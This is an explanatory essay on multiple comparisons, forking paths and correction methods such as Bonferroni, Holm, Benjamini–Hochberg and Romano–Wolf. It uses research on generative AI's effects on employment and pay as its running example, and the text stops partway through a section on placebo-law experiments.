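# Multiple comparisons and researcher degrees of freedom in the search for a new technology's effects in aggregate statistics

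## What it means to look for a technology in aggregate statistics

Economists usually look for a new technology's effects on an economy in aggregate statistics, which sum or average over many people or firms, such as employment in an occupation or national productivity. One technology can affect many of these figures, and an analyst can divide each of them by age, occupation, region or date. This creates a problem of multiple comparisons, because running many tests raises the chance that at least one shows an effect where there is none. A related problem is researcher degrees of freedom, the defensible choices about data, groups, controls and methods that an analyst can make after seeing the data.

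The current case is generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images or code on request. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, economists, central banks and statistical agencies have published many studies on whether such tools have reduced employment or made firms more productive. Their findings conflict. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) list work on both sides and see no consensus on the size of any effect, or even on when it would have begun.

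### Where people look

Most researchers start with employment in particular occupations. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), using payroll records, reports that the adjustment so far has appeared mainly in employment rather than base pay. It calls these patterns descriptive and does not claim to show how much of them AI caused. Other researchers look at the mix of jobs in the whole economy. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* tracked the shares of workers in high-, medium- and low-exposure jobs for 33 months after ChatGPT's release and found them steady.

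Unemployment can rise because more people lose jobs or because the unemployed take longer to find one. Since late 2022 it has risen more in occupations whose tasks AI can do, especially among the young, and Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, traces this to slower job finding. Workers in those occupations were not leaving their jobs any faster, so hiring is worth studying as a separate outcome. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates*, also measured larger falls in job finding in highly exposed occupations. But in a companion brief, *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026), they calculated that less exposed workers account for roughly half of the national decline since mid-2023. Even if AI explained the whole fall among exposed workers, about half of the national change would need another explanation.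 Tucker Smith (2026), in *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, looked one step earlier in the hiring process, at job advertisements.

Pay can be measured in several ways. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, reports that initial earnings fell 13% and employment fell 5 percentage points among new graduates from the most AI-exposed college majors. Part of the earnings decline came from graduates moving into lower-paying sectors. That could happen even if base pay stayed flat in every existing job, so a study of base pay could correctly find no change while a study of earnings correctly finds a decline.

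AI's effects could also appear in hours worked, productivity or counts of new software. A research review by Brookings, a Washington think tank, cites one study in which workers more exposed to AI worked longer hours. It also warns that most productivity studies cover a single team or firm, often an early adopter, and may not generalise.

### No untouched economy to compare with

ChatGPT's release had no control group like the patients in a drug trial who don't get the drug, because anyone with an internet connection could use it within days. A simple comparison of the economy before and after November 2022 would therefore attribute to AI the effects of everything else that changed in those years. Chanoi (2026), in *Navigating the research on AI's impact on work*, lists remote work, outsourcing and high interest rates among these other changes.

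Researchers therefore compare occupations that AI can affect a lot with occupations that it can affect only a little. They sort them with an exposure measure, a score for how far an occupation's tasks could be done, or are being done, with AI. These measures are usually built from O*NET, a public US database that breaks about 1,000 occupations into tasks and abilities. For example, a language model can help a receptionist transcribe and proofread, but not greet visitors. In one widely used scheme that Chanoi describes, a task counts as exposed if a language model, or a system built on one, would cut the time it takes by at least half. Computer programmers score 0.9 out of 1 under this scheme. Other measures start from what people ask chatbots to do.

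A high AI exposure score does not predict job losses. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), which ranks occupations using five outside measures, warns that a category is relative to other occupations, does not estimate how many workers AI will replace, and does not separate jobs that AI takes over from jobs that it makes easier.

With a score in hand, the standard method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in a comparison group. Here is an invented example. In November 2022 the most exposed occupations employ 200,000 people in some region and the least exposed employ 300,000. Three years later the figures are 190,000 and 306,000. Exposed employment has fallen by 5% and the rest has grown by 2%. The analyst takes that 2% as a guess at what exposed occupations would have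 done without AI, and subtracts:

−5% − (+2%) = −7 percentage points.

In practice researchers run this as a regression, often on individual workers. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) sets out a version common in studies of AI and jobs:

outcome = β × (exposure × after) + occupation effect + state effect + year effect + controls + error

The occupation effect absorbs permanent differences between occupations, such as lawyers and roofers. The year effect absorbs anything that affected all occupations equally in a given year. "After" is 1 once the technology has arrived and 0 before, so β measures how much more the outcome changed in more exposed occupations after the technology arrived. A specification is one such formula with a particular outcome, exposure measure, group of workers, start date and list of controls. Together, these choices give one estimate.

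*Practice Makes Perfect* (2026), for example, compares workers in the top quarter of occupations by exposure with workers in the bottom quarter, before and after November 2022. Its exposure index dates from 2021, so nobody could have fitted it to what happened later.

Even a perfectly measured −7 only shows how employment in the exposed occupations changed relative to the others. Suppose AI destroys no jobs, but 10,000 people move from the exposed occupations to the others. Exposed employment falls by 5%, employment in the others grows by 3.3%, and the method returns −8.3 points even though total employment hasn't changed. If AI cut employment in both groups by the same percentage, the method would return zero.

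The subtraction also assumes that, without AI, the two groups would have moved in parallel. No one can check this directly, and the nearest available check is whether they moved in parallel in earlier years. Suppose that in the three years before ChatGPT, exposed employment grew by 1% and the rest by 8%. The gap was already growing by 7 points every three years, and that rate did not change in November 2022. A difference in trend that began before the event under study is called a pre-trend. Brookings cites work by Iscenko and Millet in which job postings fell more in exposed occupations, but the fall began in 2022 before ChatGPT existed. According to the same review, *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) found something similar.

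### How much could be chance

Occupations grow and shrink for many small reasons, and surveys add sampling error. Two groups of occupations will therefore drift apart a little over any three years, even without a new technology. To interpret the −7, we need to know how often drift alone would produce a gap that large.

Researchers usually judge whether an estimate could be due to chance by its p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect and the model's assumptions held. If the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the estimate, is 3 points, an estimate of −7 points has a p-value of about 0.02. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is 0.05 or lower. This means accepting that when there is no effect, one test in twenty will still produce a significant result, called a false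 positive.

The calculation of a p-value starts by assuming no effect, so it cannot also give the probability of that assumption. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, therefore reject the common reading of a p-value of 0.02 as a 2% probability that AI had no effect. More important here, they point out that a p-value depends on every assumption behind it, including the assumption that no one chose to present the analysis because its p-value was small. If someone did, the chance of presenting a p-value of 0.02 or lower when AI had no effect is greater than 2%.

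A confidence interval gives more information. It is the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. If the assumptions hold, 95% intervals will contain the true effect in 95% of many repeated uses. For an estimate of −7 with a standard error of 3, the 95% interval runs from about −13 to −1.

With a smaller survey, the standard error might be 5, and the same estimate of −7 would have a p-value of 0.16 and an interval from about −17 to +3, so it would not be significant. The data would be compatible with the loss of a sixth of exposed employment, yet a headline might report that AI has had no effect on jobs. Greenland and colleagues describe large effects in small studies as "drowned in noise". The smaller survey has low statistical power, which is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size when it exists. If the true effect were −7, the first study would detect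 it about 65% of the time and the second about 29%.

### Counting the paths

All of this concerns a single test. Below is one plausible search, with nothing exotic in it.

| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | employment, unemployment, hiring, job postings, wages, hours | 6 |
| Exposure measure | five published scores | 5 |
| Age group | 22–25, 26–30, 31–40, 41–50, 51 and over, everyone | 6 |
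| Start date | November 2022, January 2024, January 2026 | 3 |
| Controls | none; industry; industry and region; those two and remote work | 4 |

These choices give 6 × 5 × 6 × 3 × 4 = 2,160 specifications. If AI had no effect and every assumption held, about 5% of them, or 108, would still be statistically significant. Roughly half of those would appear to show AI harming workers and half would appear to show it helping them, so a researcher could find significant results to support either conclusion.

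The choices in the table are realistic. Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025), in *AI and Jobs*, a study for the Economic Innovation Group, tested several labour-market outcomes with five exposure measures from four papers. Fairlie and Wu used two comparison groups for recent graduates (older graduates, and young people without degrees) and two definitions of unemployment, the second of which adds people who want a job but are not searching. They also compared 2026 with each of the four previous years, because the pandemic makes any single base year hard to defend. Nicole Smith (2026), in *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations*, split workers by sex and by education. Adding those two splits to the table, each with an "everyone" option, raises the number of combinations from 2,160 to 19,440.

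None of these choices is suspect in itself, and several of these researchers published their alternatives side by side, which is the honest way to handle them. The problem arises when a reader sees only one cell of the table. An analyst can also run into it without trying all 2,160 combinations. Someone who finds nothing for all workers may reason that firms stop hiring juniors first, and look at ages 22 to 25. If that shows nothing either, the analyst may suspect that 2022 was too early a start date. Each step has a good argument behind it, but the analyst considered that argument only because of the earlier results.

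Many of the 2,160 tests overlap. For example, a test of employment at ages 22 to 25 with industry controls uses the same people as one with industry and region controls, so the two will usually agree. The expected number of false positives is still 108, but overlap makes them occur in clumps. In one imaginary economy without any AI effect, almost no specification is significant, and in another, several hundred are. A clump can easily be mistaken for confirmation, because a result that holds under four sets of controls may provide little more evidence than a result that holds under one.

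### Chance and other causes

A significant gap between exposed and less exposed occupations can mislead for two different reasons, and correcting for one does little to correct for the other.

A gap in the statistics may be a product of chance and selection, in which random drift pushed one cell of the table past the threshold and someone published that cell. No real effect sustains such a gap, so there is no reason to expect it to widen further in next year's data. A researcher who had fixed the specification before seeing any data would most likely never have found it.

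The gap may also be real but have a different cause. A confounder is another cause that moves with the one under study and can be mistaken for it. *Practice Makes Perfect* ranks management, business, legal and computer occupations as the most exposed to AI, and manual and service occupations as the least. These groups differ in many ways besides their exposure to AI. Brookings lists over-hiring during the pandemic, suitability for remote work, exposure to tariffs and reliance on immigrant workers. Iscenko and Millet argue that the timing of the fall in job postings fits rising interest rates better than the launch of chatbots.

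Suppose interest rates explain the whole gap. An economist who publicly preregisters one specification and runs it once will still find the gap, because the exposed industries really did cut back. The gap will also appear in a second dataset that nobody had touched. A larger sample makes matters worse, because it narrows the confidence interval around a number that has nothing to do with AI. These safeguards all protect against chance findings, but the economist would still be wrong to attribute the gap to AI.

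A single result can also raise the possibility of both errors. Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise in graduate unemployment in summer 2026, but they did find some evidence that unemployment that year was higher in occupations where people can work remotely. They tested several relationships, so this one could be a false positive, and another summer of data would help settle that. If it is real, it becomes a confounder for other analysts, because many jobs that people can do from home also score high on AI exposure. To separate remote work from AI exposure, an analyst needs occupations that score high on one and low on the other, which more summers of the same comparison would not provide.

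## How many tests produce false findings, and how corrections work

If AI has no effect and every assumption holds, one test at the 5% level has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. Two independent tests both find nothing with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. For m independent tests at significance level α, the chance that at least one is a false positive is therefore

1 − (1 − α)^m

Statisticians call this the family-wise error rate, and they call the set of tests a family.

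| Independent tests | Chance of at least one false positive | Expected false positives | Typical (median) largest z-score, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 64% | 1 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 5 | 2.7 |

The z-score is the estimate divided by its standard error, and a result is significant at the 5% level when its z-score is beyond 1.96 in either direction. The last column gives the median z-score, ignoring sign, of the strongest result when there is no real effect. With 20 tests, the smallest p-value is below 1 − 0.5^(1/20), or 0.034, half the time, which corresponds to a z-score of 2.1. So the strongest of 20 results is usually significant even when there is no real effect.

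In the invented regional example, exposed employment fell by 7 points relative to the rest, with a standard error of 3 points. Chance alone would typically produce a largest gap of 6.4 points among 20 independent comparisons and 8.1 points among 100. The 7-point fall has a p-value of 0.02. Chance would produce a p-value that low one time in fifty in a single comparison chosen beforehand, but 33% of the time in at least one of 20 independent comparisons.

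Economic metrics are rarely independent, and correlation between them lowers these odds, though less than one might expect. In *The Romano–Wolf multiple-hypothesis correction in Stata*, Clarke, Romano and Wolf (2020) calculated the p-value cutoff that keeps the family-wise error rate at 5% across 100 tests. The cutoff is 0.0005 if the tests are independent. It rises only to 0.0012 if every pair has a correlation of 0.5, which is as strict as a correction for about 42 independent tests. At a correlation of 0.9 it is 0.0089, equivalent to about six tests. The ordinary cutoff of 0.05 is enough only if all 100 tests are perfectly correlated, and so amount to one test. There is then a 95% chance of no false positives and a 5% chance of 100.

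### One test can be enough

An analyst who runs only one test can still face these odds. Suppose the analyst plots 20 independent metrics, notices that the largest gap is in hiring at ages 22 to 25, and tests only that one. If the standard errors are similar, the metric with the largest gap also has the lowest p-value. The test therefore has a 64% chance of being a false positive, the same as if the analyst had run all 20 tests and reported the one with the lowest p-value.

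Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, distinguish this from "fishing", where a researcher runs many tests and picks out a favourable result. They think fishing is uncommon and that, more often, a researcher runs one reasonable analysis but would have run a different, equally reasonable one if the data had been different. In their hypothetical example, a study tests whether Democrats and Republicans perform differently on a maths test when its questions concern health care or the military. An effect only among men would fit the theory, because men might be more ideological, but so would an effect only among women, because women might be more sensitive to context. Many different statistical results would therefore count as support for the researcher's one scientific hypothesis.

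The hypothesis that AI is reducing employment is just as flexible. A fall in employment among the youngest workers fits it, because firms can give junior tasks to software. A fall among the oldest workers also fits, because they may be slower to learn new tools. Steady employment with falling pay fits as well.

Gelman and Loken argue that it is fair to criticise researchers for tests they never ran, because a p-value depends on data that did not occur. It is the probability of a result at least this extreme across repetitions of the study in which there is no effect. Calculating that probability requires knowing what the researcher would have done in those repetitions. A researcher who would have switched to another age group if the data had been different has a higher false-positive rate than the p-value implies, even if the switch never happened.

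The choices that can lead to false findings begin with preparing the data, before any test. Gelman and Loken discuss a study of men's arm size and their views on redistribution, in which the American result became significant only after the researchers removed two survey questions. The researchers had a sensible reason, because the two questions correlated poorly with the others, but they made the decision after seeing the data. In a 2018 blog post, *Forking paths come from choices in data processing*, Gelman sees little difference between choices in preparing data and choices in analysing them. For employment figures, such choices include whether to drop small occupations and how to treat the pandemic months.

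Gelman and Loken also pass on a warning that applies directly to exposure measures. A researcher who tries several reasonable measures and gets a significant result from only one may infer that this one is the least noisy. That inference could be correct, but it is a mistake to then judge the effect from that measure alone, as if the researcher had never tried the others.

### How small freedoms add up

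Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, measured how much a few common freedoms in collecting and analysing data raise the rate of false findings. They simulated experiments, usually with two groups of 20 people, and drew everyone from the same distribution, so any significant difference between the groups was false. They then counted how often at least one analysis was significant at the 5% level when a researcher used one or more of these freedoms. They ran 15,000 simulations for each freedom or combination of freedoms.

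| What the researcher may do | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Use either of two outcomes correlated at 0.5, or their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 people per group if the first test is not significant | 7.7% |
| Control for gender, or look for an effect that differs by gender | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and report any two of them, or all three | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

The combined rate is higher than the sum of the four separate rates because the researcher can test each outcome with each control and each pair of conditions, then repeat all of those tests with more people. The simulated experiments were small, but using a large national survey would not alone reduce false positives. When there is no effect, a test at the 5% level gives a false positive 5% of the time, whatever the sample size.

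To show that this can happen with real data, Simmons and colleagues randomly assigned 20 students to hear either the Beatles song "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece. After adjusting for the ages of the students' fathers, they found that the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger than the other group, with a p-value of 0.04. The finding was false, because the students' ages came from their dates of birth, which a song cannot change.

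Waiting for more data is also a researcher degree of freedom. Simmons and colleagues simulated a researcher who starts with 10 people per group, tests again after adding each person to each group, and stops at the first significant result or at 50 per group. This researcher found a false effect 22% of the time.

Labour statistics usually arrive monthly, so anyone following them is in a similar position. Suppose each month adds one independent reading of the gap between exposed and other occupations, and an analyst recalculates the average gap since ChatGPT's release and tests it each time. If AI has no effect, the chance that at least one of these tests is significant is about 25% after 20 months and about 32% after 50, roughly the time from the release to the end of 2026. This chance rises more slowly than it would for unrelated metrics because successive averages share most of their data,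 but it approaches 100% if the testing continues indefinitely.

Statisticians have methods for setting stricter cutoffs when someone plans to test repeatedly. Lazic (2021), in *Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives*, notes that these methods are rare outside clinical trials. In public debate about AI and jobs, nobody plans in advance when to test the data. A gap can draw no comment for 30 months and then become news in the month it first passes the cutoff for significance.

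### Why lucky estimates are too large

Selecting significant results also exaggerates real effects. Suppose that AI has reduced exposed employment by 2 points relative to the rest, and that the standard error is again 3 points. An estimate is significant only if it is more than 5.9 points (1.96 × 3) from zero, which happens about 10% of the time. The significant estimates average 7.3 points in size, or 3.6 times the true effect, and about 4% of them have the wrong sign, which would mean that AI raised employment.

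So readers should expect an estimate of about −7 if the truth is −2 and analysts publish only significant results. Gelman and Carlin (2014) call this factor the exaggeration ratio, and they recommend that researchers calculate it using a plausible effect size from outside the study. They acknowledge that finding one is hard, and for a technology as new as generative AI there is little past experience to draw on.

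Significant results greatly overstate effects when statistical power is low. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) estimates that the median power in a collection of randomised trials was 13%. At that power, a significant result overstates the effect by a factor of about 2.9 on average. *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) gives another example at 13% power. The true effect is 0.20 standard deviations, but no estimate smaller than 0.49 can be significant, so any significant estimate must be more than double the true effect. This is why it is a mistake to infer, as people often do, that an effect must be very strong if it shows up in noisy data.

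### The same search spread over many teams

Suppose 20 teams each choose one specification in advance and run it once on unrelated data. If AI has no effect, there is still a 64% chance that at least one team finds a significant result. Each team can truthfully say that it ran a single test. But if the other teams don't publish their null results, readers will see only one careful study with a low p-value, and they will be misled just as if one analyst had run 20 tests and hidden 19.

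In *It must be very hard to publish null results*, Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026) tried to measure this filter in political science. They collected 101,475 articles published since 2010 in 156 journals. They checked a language model against answers that experts had settled, then used it to classify the results reported in each abstract. Of the 39,820 articles that used statistics, 94% reported a significant result in the abstract, and fewer than 2% reported only null results.

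To work out how many nulls there should have been, Briggs and colleagues assumed that three quarters of the hypotheses that political scientists test are correct and that the average test has a power of 25%. The share of tests that come out null is then

1 − (0.75 × 0.25) − (0.25 × 0.05) = 0.80.

If a study runs five independent tests, each with an 80% chance of a null result, the chance that all five are null is about a third (0.8⁵). Correlation between the tests would raise that chance. To explain the gap between a third and 2%, significant results would have to be 10 to 100 times more likely than null ones to be published, depending on the assumptions. This estimate combines all the causes of the difference, including authors abandoning projects, authors leaving null results out of abstracts, and editors rejecting papers. Briggs and colleagues cannot separate them.

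Results for economics are less one-sided. In *Beyond Publication Bias*, Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues (2026) followed up hypotheses that economists had registered before running randomised trials. Eight to nine years later, 58% of the hypotheses still had no available result, but 64% of the available results were null. When the team prompted researchers to report more, the new results were null about as often as the old ones, so the recovered results do not appear to have been withheld for being null. Most research on AI and jobs, however, is observational, and there is usually no list of the original questions to check it against.

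The filter may also work differently on this topic, favouring clear results, whether or not they show an effect, over muddled ones. After years of predictions of mass unemployment, "no effect so far" is newsworthy, and several prominent institutions have published that finding.

Shared data add to the problem. Lazic points out that nearly 15,000 published papers use one American health survey, NHANES. Even if every team corrects for its own tests, so many teams analyse the same data in different ways that someone will probably find and report each chance pattern. Economists who study AI also rely heavily on a few public surveys, so a fluke in one of them can appear in several papers that look like independent confirmation.

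### Three corrections on one table

The simplest remedy for multiple comparisons is to require stronger evidence from each test. The table below lists 20 metrics from an imaginary study of AI, ordered by p-value.

| Rank | Metric | p-value | Holm cutoff | Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Job postings for programmers | 0.0004 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | Hiring, ages 22–25 | 0.0019 | 0.0026 | 0.0050 |
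| 3 | Employment, ages 22–25 | 0.0027 | 0.0028 | 0.0075 |
| 4 | Time graduates take to find work | 0.0085 | 0.0029 | 0.0100 |
| 5 | Agency workers' hours | 0.0130 | 0.0031 | 0.0125 |
| 6 | Freelance earnings | 0.0140 | 0.0033 | 0.0150 |
| 7 | Starting pay | 0.0310 | 0.0036 | 0.0175 |
| 8 | New business registrations | 0.0440 | 0.0038 | 0.0200 |
| 9–20 | Twelve other metrics | 0.08 to 0.96 | 0.0042 to 0.05 | 0.0225 to 0.05 |

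Without any correction, eight metrics are significant at the 5% level.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, here 0.05 ÷ 20 = 0.0025, and applies that cutoff to every metric. Only job postings and youth hiring pass. This keeps the chance of at least one false positive to at most 5%, because that chance cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, 20 × 0.0025. The limit holds however the tests are related, but the cutoff is stricter than necessary when the metrics are correlated.

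Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni but misses fewer real effects. It first compares the lowest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 20, as Bonferroni does. If that metric passes, the cutoff for the next lowest is 0.05 ÷ 19, then 0.05 ÷ 18, and so on until a metric fails. The cutoff can loosen because, if the first finding is real, only 19 metrics are left that could produce a false positive. If the first finding is false, the error has already happened, and the first step limited the chance of that. Youth employment, with a p-value of 0.0027, fails under Bonferroni but passes at Holm's third step. Graduates' search time then fails, and the procedure stops with three findings.

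Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant, instead of the chance of any false positive. Their method gives each metric a cutoff of its rank × 0.05 ÷ 20. The analyst finds the lowest row in the table whose p-value is within its cutoff, and accepts that row and everything above it. That row is freelance earnings, at rank 6 (0.0140 against a cutoff of 0.0150), so six metrics are significant. Agency workers' hours slightly miss their own cutoff but are included because a lower row passed.

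With a cutoff of 0.014, 20 tests of effects that don't exist would produce 20 × 0.014 = 0.28 false positives on average, which is 4.7% of six findings. If the analyst kept all eight uncorrected results, the cutoff would be 0.044 and the expected number of false positives would be 0.88, or 11% of eight. Benjamini and Hochberg proved that their procedure keeps the false discovery rate at or below 5% when the tests are independent. That rate is an average over many uses, so it does not mean that each of the six findings has a 95% chance of being real.

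The choice between the two goals depends on how people will use the answer. Benjamini and Hochberg re-examined a trial of a heart-attack treatment in 421 patients, with 15 comparisons of deaths and complications. The fall in deaths had a p-value of 0.0095, which fails Bonferroni's cutoff of 0.0033 but passes theirs. They argue that a doctor choosing between treatments looks at the whole set of benefits, and that one false item among several would not change the choice. The same reasoning suits an economist screening hundreds of occupations to decide which deserve closer study. It suits a single headline much less well, because the whole story is wrong if the metric it reports is a false finding.

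### Corrections for correlated metrics

Bonferroni and Holm use only the p-values, so they have to allow for the worst way the tests might be related. Hiring and employment among the same young workers will usually rise and fall together, and a method that measured this overlap could use a looser cutoff without making more errors. Westfall and Young developed such a method in 1993, and Romano and Wolf (2005), in *Stepwise Multiple Testing as Formalized Data Snooping*, developed one that works in more situations. Both methods estimate the overlap by resampling, which means building many artificial datasets from the real one. As Clarke and colleagues describe it, the Romano–Wolf procedure runs roughly as follows.

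1. For each of the 20 metrics, divide the estimate by its standard error.
2. Build a new dataset of the same size by drawing units at random from the original, with some drawn twice and others not at all. Keep all 20 metrics for each unit together, so that any correlation between them carries over.
3. Measure how far each new estimate is from the original one, in standard errors. These differences come only from the random drawing, so they imitate a world without an effect.
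4. Write down the largest of the 20 differences, ignoring sign, and repeat steps 2 to 4 many times.
5. Take the value that only 5% of those largest differences exceed. Any metric whose original result is beyond that value is significant.
6. Set those metrics aside and repeat the comparison for the rest, whose cutoff will be the same or lower.

For 20 independent metrics, the z-score needed at step 5 would be about 3.0, almost the same as under Bonferroni. If the 20 metrics were near-copies of one another, the threshold would fall towards 1.96.

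The Westfall–Young method also uses resampling, but unlike the Romano–Wolf method, it requires a condition called subset pivotality. Roughly, how any group of test results varies together must not depend on whether the hypotheses outside the group are true. Clarke and colleagues note that this fails for the correlations among three variables, because how the estimates of two correlations vary together depends on the true value of the third.

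For aggregate statistics, the choice of unit in step 2 matters a lot. If a software slump hits all programmers at once, a survey of 10,000 programmers contains much less information about occupations in general than a survey of 10,000 unrelated workers would. An analyst who resamples individual workers will treat the slump as 10,000 separate events and get standard errors and cutoffs that are too small. Resampling whole occupations avoids this, but there are only a few hundred occupations to resample.

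### Which tests belong together

Every correction needs a count of the tests, and researchers disagree about whether to count every test of a hypothesis, every test in a paper, or every test a researcher has run in their career. Lazic calls current practice arbitrary and shows that researchers can get a more lenient correction by sorting their tests into many small families. If the analyst of the 20 invented metrics described them as four unrelated families of five, the Bonferroni cutoff would rise from 0.0025 to 0.01, and graduates' search time and youth employment would become significant. The chance of a false positive somewhere in the study would rise from 5% to as much as 20%.

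Frane (2020), in *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem*, accepts that the choice involves judgement but denies that it is arbitrary, comparing it to choosing an adequate sample size. A study of language models, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), offers a usable rule. Tests belong to the same family if the researcher could have picked the best result from among them. If the researcher commits to a hypothesis before the study and gives it its own measurement, there is nothing to pick from, so correcting it for unrelated tests would waste statistical power. By this rule, the 20 metrics form one family if the analyst was ready to announce an effect of AI based on any one of them. If the analyst had publicly named youth employment as the main test beforehand, its p-value of 0.0027 could be reported without correction.

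Rubin (2024), in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections*, argues for correcting much less often. He distinguishes joint claims from individual ones. "AI has affected at least one of these 20 metrics" is a joint claim with 20 chances to be wrong, so it needs a correction. "AI has affected youth employment" is an individual claim that depends on one test, which has a 5% error rate no matter how many other tests the analyst runs. Rubin extends this to millions of tests in the same study. He adds that a researcher who corrects for a joint claim but makes only individual ones loses statistical power without any benefit.

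Rubin is correct about any hypothesis fixed in advance, or when readers see all 20 results and give them equal attention. But people seldom use results that way. Benjamini and Hochberg start from the observation that researchers select the significant results for emphasis. If an analyst discusses youth employment because it had the lowest p-value, the hypothesis depends on the data. The 5% error rate applies to youth employment as one of the many metrics tested, not to whichever metric had the lowest p-value, which is the one readers hear about.

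Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus (2021), in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, treat testing rules as a way to discourage researchers from running studies in the hope of a chance finding. In their model, Bonferroni is the best rule if a study costs the same however many hypotheses it tests. If each hypothesis adds its full share of the cost, no correction is needed, because the added cost already discourages researchers from testing more hypotheses just to get lucky. Using the actual costs of clinical trials, they arrive at a correction between these two. Where a 5% threshold is right for one hypothesis, they suggest 3.2% for each of two and 2.6% for each of three, compared with 2.5% and 1.7% under Bonferroni.

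The model is meant for experiments whose designs researchers fix beforehand, and it leaves out selective reporting. Its logic still suggests strict rules for searching public statistics for AI's effects, because an economist can test another age group by changing one line of code, while a drug company must spend millions to recruit another group of patients.

### The case against adjusting

Some researchers reject these corrections altogether. The best-known argument against them is *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990), by the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman. He argues that routine adjustment assumes chance is the default explanation for everything, which he calls the "universal null hypothesis", and that this contradicts the premise of empirical research that nature follows regular laws. Adjustment also makes researchers miss more real effects, and he thinks they should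 be willing to explore leads that may turn out to be wrong. Savitz and Olshan (1995), in *Multiple Comparisons and Related Issues in the Interpretation of Epidemiologic Data*, also consider the worry about multiple comparisons unwarranted. Thomas Perneger, in *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments*, finds it absurd that the meaning of a result should depend on how many other tests someone ran. He recommends that researchers simply describe which tests they performed and why.

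Frane replies that corrections do not require anyone to believe that all effects are zero, because even two true null hypotheses nearly double the family-wise error rate. Bonferroni also allows a conclusion about each metric separately, not only about the whole set. Any weaker standard makes real effects easier to detect, so missed effects alone cannot justify one. When power is low, Frane recommends a larger sample. Where that is impossible, researchers should wait to make claims until a better study confirms the pattern, and they should not treat a non-significant result as proof of no effect.

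Frane's argument is logically stronger. But Rothman's practical worry matters more for aggregate statistics than for medicine, because economists may be unable to get a larger sample when the number of economies and the years since 2022 are limited. In the regional example, a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests lowers the chance of detecting a true effect of −7 points from 65% to about 25%. If a study applied the correction and found no significant effect, that would be weak evidence about whether AI had reduced employment in exposed occupations by 7%.

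*The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) points out that correction also makes the effects that pass more exaggerated. With a standard error of 3 points, a result has to exceed 9.1 points to be significant after correction for 20 tests. If the true effect is 2 points, any significant estimate will be at least four and a half times the size of the true effect. A low corrected p-value is therefore good evidence that a result is not pure chance, but poor evidence of how large the effect is.

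Analysts can reduce the number of tests instead of requiring stronger evidence from each one. They can combine several outcomes into one index, or name one main test and label the others exploratory. They can also show the results of all reasonable specifications together in a specification curve, or search one part of the data and test what they find on another. Practice still varies. Viviano and colleagues found that, in five leading economics journals, the share of experimental papers that made some adjustment for multiple testing rose from zero in 2010 to 39% in 2020.

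### Unreported tests and other causes

A correction accounts only for the tests that someone counts. Suppose an analyst tries 200 independent specifications, writes up 20, and applies a Bonferroni correction for 20. Each test has a false-positive rate of 0.25%, so the chance of at least one false positive across all 200 is 39% instead of 5%. A reader of the paper would see a proper correction for 20 tests and could not tell that the analyst had run another 180.

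With forking paths, even an honest analyst cannot supply the number of tests to correct for. According to Lazic, someone who has explored the data would need to count every test they might have run if they had noticed another pattern. The choice of correction method can also become a fork. In the table of invented metrics, an analyst could report two, three or six significant findings, each using a respectable method, and could choose the method after seeing which gives the preferred answer.

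No correction for multiple comparisons can rule out other causes of a gap. Rubin stresses that a test's error rate covers only random sampling error, not mistakes in the theory, the measurements or the method. If interest rates explained the whole 7-point gap, halving the standard error to 1.5 points would still lower the p-value to about 0.000003. That is below 0.000023, the Bonferroni cutoff for all 2,160 specifications counted earlier.

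## Experiments with placebo events and with many analysts

The false-positive rates given so far come from formulas and simulated data, which fit the methods' assumptions more closely than real labour statistics do. Economists have also measured how often standard methods give wrong results on real data. Some invent an event that cannot have had an effect and count how often a method detects an effect. Others give many analysts the same data and question and compare their answers.

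### Laws that never existed

Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2004), in *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?*, used data on the wages of US women aged 25 to 50 from the Current Population Survey, a large government household survey. The data cover all 50 states from 1979 to 1999 and include about 540,000 women with earnings. In each trial, they randomly picked 25 states and a year between 1985 and 1995, and treated those states as having passed an imaginary law that year. They then estimated the law's effect on wages by difference-in-differences, and repeated this with at least 200 imaginary laws.

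A sound test at the 5% level would find a significant effect of these placebo laws about 5% of the time. With data on individual women, the standard method found a significant effect 67.5% of the time. Part of the excess arose because women in the same state and year are affected by the same local economy, just as programmers are affected by the same slump in the software industry. But when the team averaged the women's data into one figure per state and year, the rate was still about 44%.

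The false effects averaged about 2% of wages, a plausible size for the effect of a real policy, so a reader would have had no reason to suspect them.

### Why long series mislead

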